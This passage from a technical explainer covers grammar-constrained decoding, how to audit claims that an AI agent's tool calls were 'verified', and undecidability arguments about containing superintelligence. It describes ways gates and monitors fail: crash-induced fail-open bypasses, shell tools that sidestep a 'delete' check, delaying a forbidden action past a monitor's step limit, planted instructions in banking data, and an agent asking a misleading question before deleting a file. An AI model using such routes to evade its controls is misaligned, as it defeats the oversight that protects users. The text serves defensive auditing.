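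Iturbide and colleagues fix this by backtracking. When generation is stuck after `0.7`, the software deletes the `7`, permanently blocks it after `0.`, and draws again. If even the empty output has no options left, the software reports failure. Backtracking changes the probabilities of the outputs but not which outputs are possible. In this example, the outputs that could finish without backtracking had a total probability of only 0.566, so each becomes about 1.77 times as likely.

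Another remedy is to apply the filter before keeping the top 200 options, so that an allowed one always remains. This can make new outputs possible, such as `0.7`. Backtracking is also unsuitable for an agent that has already acted, since removing `delete` from the output does not restore the deleted file.

Even with a filter, a length limit can cut off an output before it is complete. Mündler and colleagues say this problem caused most of the errors that remained when they did not use automatic completion. In one case, a diffusion model had a single blank left where the grammar required several more symbols. Zhang and colleagues found that every invalid output in their experiments had reached the maximum length, typically after repeating spaces or line breaks.

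Counting the remaining tokens would solve the problem exactly, because the completions that fit within a limit form a finite, and therefore regular, language. When Mündler and colleagues tried this, the automata became too large for practical use. A simpler method works for left-to-right generation under the nesting rule. The software keeps one token in reserve for each open file and blocks any token that would use up the reserve.

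### Changed probabilities

Filtering one step at a time gives different probabilities from generating freely and discarding the outputs that break the rule. Suppose a model begins with `open` with probability 0.9 and `read` with probability 0.1. After `read`, it always stops. After `open`, it stops immediately with probability 0.99 and emits `close` before stopping with probability 0.01.

| Output | No filter | Discarding violations | Filtering each step |
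|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| `open close` | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.9 |
| `read` | 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.1 |

The filter does not block `open`, because `open close` is allowed. One step later it blocks the end symbol, so all of the probability goes to an output that the model almost never produced. Generating whole outputs and discarding the ones that break the rule avoids this, but here it would take about nine attempts on average to get an allowed output, and far more if the model rarely follows the rule.

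*AdapTrack* (2025) describes the same effect in code completion. The filter blocks the most probable function name partway through, and the model has to continue with a name that begins the same way, even if one with a different beginning was much more probable. The paper proposes using rejection sampling to decide when to go back and change the earlier token.

Enforcing the specification during generation often helps because it shifts probability from invalid answers to valid ones. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that filtering the final answer generally improves it if the reasoning before it stays the same. Filtering the reasoning as well can help, but only if the lines of reasoning the constraint allows meet a further condition.

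These changes do not affect containment, which depends only on which outputs are possible. They may affect quality, so quality test results obtained without a filter may not hold when the model runs with one.

### Errors in the filter

The guarantee depends on both the grammar and the filter's code being correct. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* tested several filters on samples whose validity was known. One filter, Formatron, accepted only 67% of the valid SQL queries because it rejected those that rename a column. The paper's own filter rejected a few valid samples, partly because its code did not handle characters split across tokens. An SQL grammar taken from an earlier tool could not parse the word NOT in conditions.

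All of these errors block valid outputs, which is inconvenient but does not break the specification. Errors that let invalid outputs through do break it, but the tests were less able to find them because the Java, Go and SQL samples were all valid. Only the JSON samples included invalid ones. Some tools deliberately accept the risk of such errors, including SynCode, which checks at most the first two grammar symbols in each token. This is faster but can let invalid tokens through.

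A separate parser can catch such errors if its own grammar is correct and it checks each finished output before anything acts on it.

### Filtering by two grammars at once

A filter for grammar G guarantees that finished outputs belong to L(G). If they must also satisfy another rule S, the developer has to prove that L(G) ⊆ S or enforce S as well. When S is regular, a single filter can enforce both, because the product construction combines G and S into one grammar.

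When S is context-free, we can run two filters side by side and allow a token only if both accept it. Every finished output then satisfies both specifications, but the model may reach a point where it can't finish. Suppose the file agent must obey the nesting rule and also a logging rule that any run that opens a file must end with exactly one file still open. If the agent emits `open`, the nesting filter accepts it because `open close` is allowed, and the logging filter accepts it because `open` alone is allowed. The agent then can't finish, because the nesting rule requires it to close every file and the logging rule requires it to leave one open.

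No string that begins with `open` satisfies both rules, because one requires every file to be closed at the end and the other requires at least one to be open. The agent can keep reading, opening and closing files, but whenever one filter would allow the end symbol, the other blocks it. Only the length limit stops the run, and the output breaks at least one of the rules.

To prevent this, a joint filter would have to test whether

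L(G) ∩ S ∩ uΣ* ≠ ∅.

If *u* is the empty string, this question becomes whether two context-free languages share any string, which is undecidable. So no algorithm can provide an exact joint filter for every pair of grammars. Hopcroft and Ullman's puzzle 10/101, 011/11, 101/011 has no solution, so if two grammars encode its upper and lower rows as before, no string belongs to both languages. Two separate filters would still let the model write 10101101101… forever, because each row can continue this way.

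Some pairs of rules have an exact joint filter. For example, the nesting rule and the logging rule are both visibly pushdown, with `open` as the call and `close` as the return, so their intersection is also visibly pushdown. A filter for the intersection would block the first `open`.

Even when two separate filters get stuck, the output still obeys a rule like the ask rule, because the filter for such a rule accepts only partial outputs that already obey it. For other rules, it is worth some effort to prove that L(G) ⊆ S. The filter for S is then unnecessary, because every string that completes the output under G satisfies S.

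## Judging a claim that a model's outputs were verified

A developer who says that a model's outputs "were verified" may mean a proof about the network's weights, a sampled comparison with a learned automaton, or a filter that blocks forbidden tokens. These support very different conclusions. A reviewer can find out which one the developer means, and how much it is worth, by asking six questions in order:

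1. Which output language does the claim cover? The developer should state the prompts, the decoding rule and the length limit, and whether the claim includes unfinished outputs. It has to include them if the agent's tool calls run as soon as it emits them.
2. What is the specification, and in what formalism? The reviewer needs the automaton or grammar itself, with its alphabet. The written policy is not enough, because people make mistakes when they translate a policy into symbols.
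3. Which side is regular? "One of them" is not an adequate answer. An algorithm can check any context-free model against a regular specification, but no algorithm can check a regular model against every context-free specification.
4. Which procedure did the developer run? If the tool can answer "unknown" or run out of time, the reviewer should ask whether it did.
5. Is the result exact or approximate? If the developer enlarged or shrank either language, the direction determines whether a pass or a reported violation is reliable. A sampled result needs an error rate, a confidence level and a description of the samples.
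6. Does the result concern the network, a surrogate or a filter?

Once the reviewer knows the kind of model and the kind of specification, they can look up in the following table whether a complete algorithm exists and what its worst-case complexity is.

| Model side | Specification side | Decidable? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton or context-free grammar | Deterministic finite automaton | Yes | Polynomial time |
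| Finite automaton | Nondeterministic finite automaton | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Context-free grammar | Nondeterministic finite automaton | Yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Context-free grammar | Balanced strings | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Context-free grammar | XML document type definition | Yes | At most exponential time |
| Context-free grammar | Regular hedge grammar | Yes | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Context-free grammar | Superdeterministic pushdown automaton | Yes | At most doubly exponential time |
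| Visibly pushdown automaton | Visibly pushdown automaton, same split | Yes | Polynomial time if both are deterministic, otherwise EXPTIME-complete |
| Context-free grammar | Visibly pushdown automaton | No | 2EXPTIME-complete if outputs have a limited number of unmatched symbols |
| Finite automaton | Deterministic pushdown automaton, or grammar of forbidden strings | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Finite automaton | Unambiguous grammar | Yes | In PSPACE |
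| Context-free grammar | Any of the previous three | No | – |
| Finite automaton or context-free grammar | Arbitrary context-free grammar | No | – |
| Fixed-precision network | Deterministic finite automaton | Yes | Exponential space for transformers with unique-hard attention |
| Fixed-precision network | Arbitrary context-free grammar | No | – |
| Unlimited-precision network | Finite automaton | No | – |
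| Any network, at most *n* symbols | Finite automaton or context-free grammar | Yes | Finding a violation is in NP if *n* is in unary |

A developer's claim can still be true where the table has a "No", but the developer then needs a proof for that particular pair, like the short argument that L(G) obeys the nesting rule. The reviewer should ask for that proof, preferably in a form a computer can check.

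### Auditing one claim

Suppose a report makes this invented claim: "The agent's tool calls are formally verified against our safety grammar." The grammar requires the agent to close every file it opens and to ask immediately before each deletion. The claim could mean three things.

A claim that a model's outputs were verified could mean that the network never produces a forbidden sequence, whatever its input. The developer would then need a proof that covers the weights, the arithmetic, the decoding rule and every possible tool result. An algorithm for this check exists if the network has fixed precision, because a deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise the allowed sequences. But running it is infeasible for a model of the size that companies deploy, so the developer has to explain how the proof avoids that computation. If an automatic tool produced the proof, the reviewer should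 ask whether the tool is sound, meaning that it approves only networks that satisfy the specification. Sälzer and colleagues remark that many methods for interpreting transformers are not sound.

The claim could mean that a surrogate for the network satisfies the grammar. In that case the reviewer needs to know how the developer learned the surrogate, whether it passed its final test against the network, and which strings the test used. The developer can conclude at most that violations are probably rare among strings like the ones tested.

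The claim could also mean that a gate, a program between the model and its tools, rejects every call that would break the grammar. The evidence is then about the gate, which is ordinary software. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) shows in a theorem that no model output can trigger a denied action if the gate is deterministic, contains no language model and handles every call. A reviewer should therefore look for any route to a tool that bypasses the gate, and test the gate with forbidden sequences as well as allowed ones.

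A claim of verification also depends on what happens when the gate fails. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let a call through if the checking code crashes, so that bugs in the gate do not block legitimate work. This is reasonable in an experiment on task success, but it undermines a safety guarantee, because an attacker can bypass the gate with an input that crashes the check.

The invented claim most plausibly refers to a gate, which can provide a strong guarantee. "Enforced" would describe the gate's role better than "verified", because nobody has proved anything about the agent's own behaviour.

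Judging a claim that something was "verified" requires knowing what was checked. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into "statically verified" gates. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy, and an ordinary program then checks whether each rule can work with the available tools. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The program repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of those for a retailer.

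This verification covers the rules but does not prove that they express the whole policy. Yu and colleagues compared the agent's calls with a separate reference version of the policy, counting only calls that change something. With the gate, violations fell from 234 of 353 such calls to 3 of 116 in the airline tests, and from 188 of 611 to 40 of 582 in the retail tests. A working gate enforces its own rules exactly, so the remaining violations presumably come from clauses that the compiled rules missed or weakened.

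### Form and harm

A grammar can guarantee that a tool call is valid JSON, or that an `ask` comes directly before each `delete`, but not that the question was honest. An agent that asks "May I tidy up this folder?" and then deletes the only copy of a syllabus has still produced the allowed string `ask delete`.

Adding the text of the question to the alphabet would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to specify which questions describe the deletion accurately. Truth is even harder to specify, because a formal language either contains the sentence "Your refund has been sent" or does not, while the sentence may be true for one customer and false for the next. A developer can sometimes use a rule about the order of events instead, such as allowing the sentence only after the payment tool has reported a successful refund. This works for facts that a reliable tool reports, but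 it does not cover most of what a model might say in a free-text field.

Bollig makes a similar point about image classifiers. Verifying that a network recognises dogs requires a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and with such a definition we would probably not need the network. Developers can still specify narrower properties, for example that small changes to a picture do not change the network's answer.

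One way around this is to let a second model judge the meaning and to write the specification in terms of its verdicts. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses gates of this kind. One example rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the list, but only a fallible judge can tell whether the text contains personal data. Ray therefore uses "certified" relative to a fixed set of yes-or-no judgements and says that it does not mean "universal semantic safety". If the judge misses some personal data, even a perfect gate will let it through. The information available about a message also determines the best achievable trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, which combining judges that see the same information cannot improve.

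Harm can also occur when every judgement is correct. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on banking tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data that the agent read. The gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases the agent followed the planted instructions and paid someone the user had paid before. The policy allowed such payments, so no check against it could have found a violation.

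### When the specification is about what code does

Agents also write programs, and a specification may concern what those programs do. A parser can tell whether a text is valid Python, but "the program never deletes a file without asking" is a rule about what happens when the program runs, so Rice's theorem becomes relevant. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as its size.

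Rice's theorem is about the results of a computation, but the halting problem also rules out a general check on an agent's actions. An agent can write a program that simulates a Turing machine and, if the machine halts, deletes a file without asking first.

The specification in this case is the set of all program texts that obey the rule, and even membership in that set is undecidable. A reviewer with a single finished output may therefore have no method guaranteed to determine whether the specification allows it. A perfect filter for the rule is impossible for the same reason.

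Some rules are harder to check than others. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must base every decision on evidence a machine can check. If a rule forbids an action, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program until the action occurs, but it cannot certify every safe program as safe. It cannot even confirm every violation of a rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. The program may publish something when run with one secret and nothing so far when run with another. If the second run never publishes, the output depends on the secret, but no observer can always tell whether that run will stay silent or is only slow.

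With a time limit, the rule becomes decidable, because a checker can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, a checker that is always right takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that answers well before the limit is wrong about that program.

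Practical checkers avoid this by refusing some safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which decides whether small extension programs may run inside an operating system's kernel, accepts only those it can prove safe. Hard cases may also be rare when nobody is trying to create them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Watching the first eight steps of each run missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe programs, depending on their length, and watching 128 steps missed none. But an attacker can write a program that waits until step 129 to perform the forbidden action.

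### From undecidability to the impossibility of safe AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses these theorems to argue for a much broader conclusion, that no one can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine (one far more intelligent than any human). Its core argument is the same reduction from the halting problem, with harming humans in place of deleting a file. The reduction proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will harm humans.

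To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. Restricting the programs and inputs helps in verifying train-scheduling software, but they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions.

The argument is strongest for agents that run code they write or receive. If an agent will run any program someone gives it, the problem is undecidable even for that one fixed agent, because its inputs include arbitrary programs. Attackers can also deliberately choose the hard cases.

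In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while developers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Developers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The Centre accepts that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice, which it considers a major source of risk.

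The theorem also depends on its definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Blocking every deletion would prevent all harmful deletions, but it would not count as containment because it would also block harmless ones. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect separation of harmful and harmless programs, but not a cautious rule that never permits the harmful action.

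Such a guarantee is also possible for a system that can carry out any computation. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But if an interpreter for a full programming language has no connection to the file system, it is easy to prove that it never deletes a file, even though much of its behaviour is undecidable.

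Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods are possible, with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* does not include the paragraph where they concede this, so a reviewer who finds the argument cited elsewhere should check which version it comes from.

### Building only machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary systems, and propose building only systems that provably halt. A feed-forward network always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation. If its inputs have L bits, an algorithm could in principle test all 2^L of them. More practically, a "judge function" could check each output and replace any it rejects with a safe default. An agent that calls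 the network in a loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues add a step counter, or a penalty that grows until it exceeds any possible reward.

A guarantee of halting is useful because the judge can then examine every output before anything acts on it. But Melo and colleagues also write that it makes other non-trivial properties decidable, which is false without a further limit on the inputs. Suppose an agent receives a number *n* and simulates a Turing machine for *n* steps. If the machine has halted by then, the agent emits `delete` without asking. This agent halts on every input, and it obeys the ask rule on all inputs if and only if the machine never halts, so no algorithm can check every agent of this kind. The transformers with an undecidable emptiness problem also halt on every input.

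Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection, about systems that modify themselves. It may be possible to check one finite system, though this can take an impractical amount of computation, but a guarantee for a self-modifying system must cover whatever it becomes next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification, and concludes that a lasting guarantee is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

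That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Suppose a system alternates forever between two versions of the file agent, and both obey the ask rule. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet we can prove that it always obeys the rule by checking containment for each version and proving that the system only alternates between them. A developer could also require a proof for each new version before installing it, though this would sometimes mean refusing a safe improvement. The objection is still a good reason for a reviewer to ask which version of the system a proof covers, since a proof for one version is no evidence about the next.

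### From a decidable check to a safe system

It is a mistake to treat a decidable check as proof of safety, but there is a good case for designing systems that allow such checks. An exact check covers infinitely many outputs, which testing cannot do, and an ordinary computer can run it in a moment for a small grammar. The developer can also choose a simple specification and filter from the start, instead of trying to analyse an arbitrary system afterwards.

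We can know that a class of problems is decidable without knowing the answer in a particular case. Melo and colleagues point out that guaranteed halting does not make a system aligned, and that the same methods can produce a provably misaligned system. An algorithm that decides the problem may also be far too slow to run. A program with *m* bits of memory has up to 2^*m* states, and Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right can need on the order of 2^*m* steps.

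Even a completed check that passes covers only the actions its alphabet represents. The file agent's grammar G passes the ask rule, but if the agent also has a tool that runs shell commands, it can delete files without emitting `delete`.

The developer in the invented example could fix most of these problems by making a narrower claim: "Our gate handles every tool call, and no `delete` reaches the file system unless the call directly before it was an `ask`." A reviewer can test that claim by inspecting the gate and the list of tools. The developer would need other evidence to show that the user understood the question.
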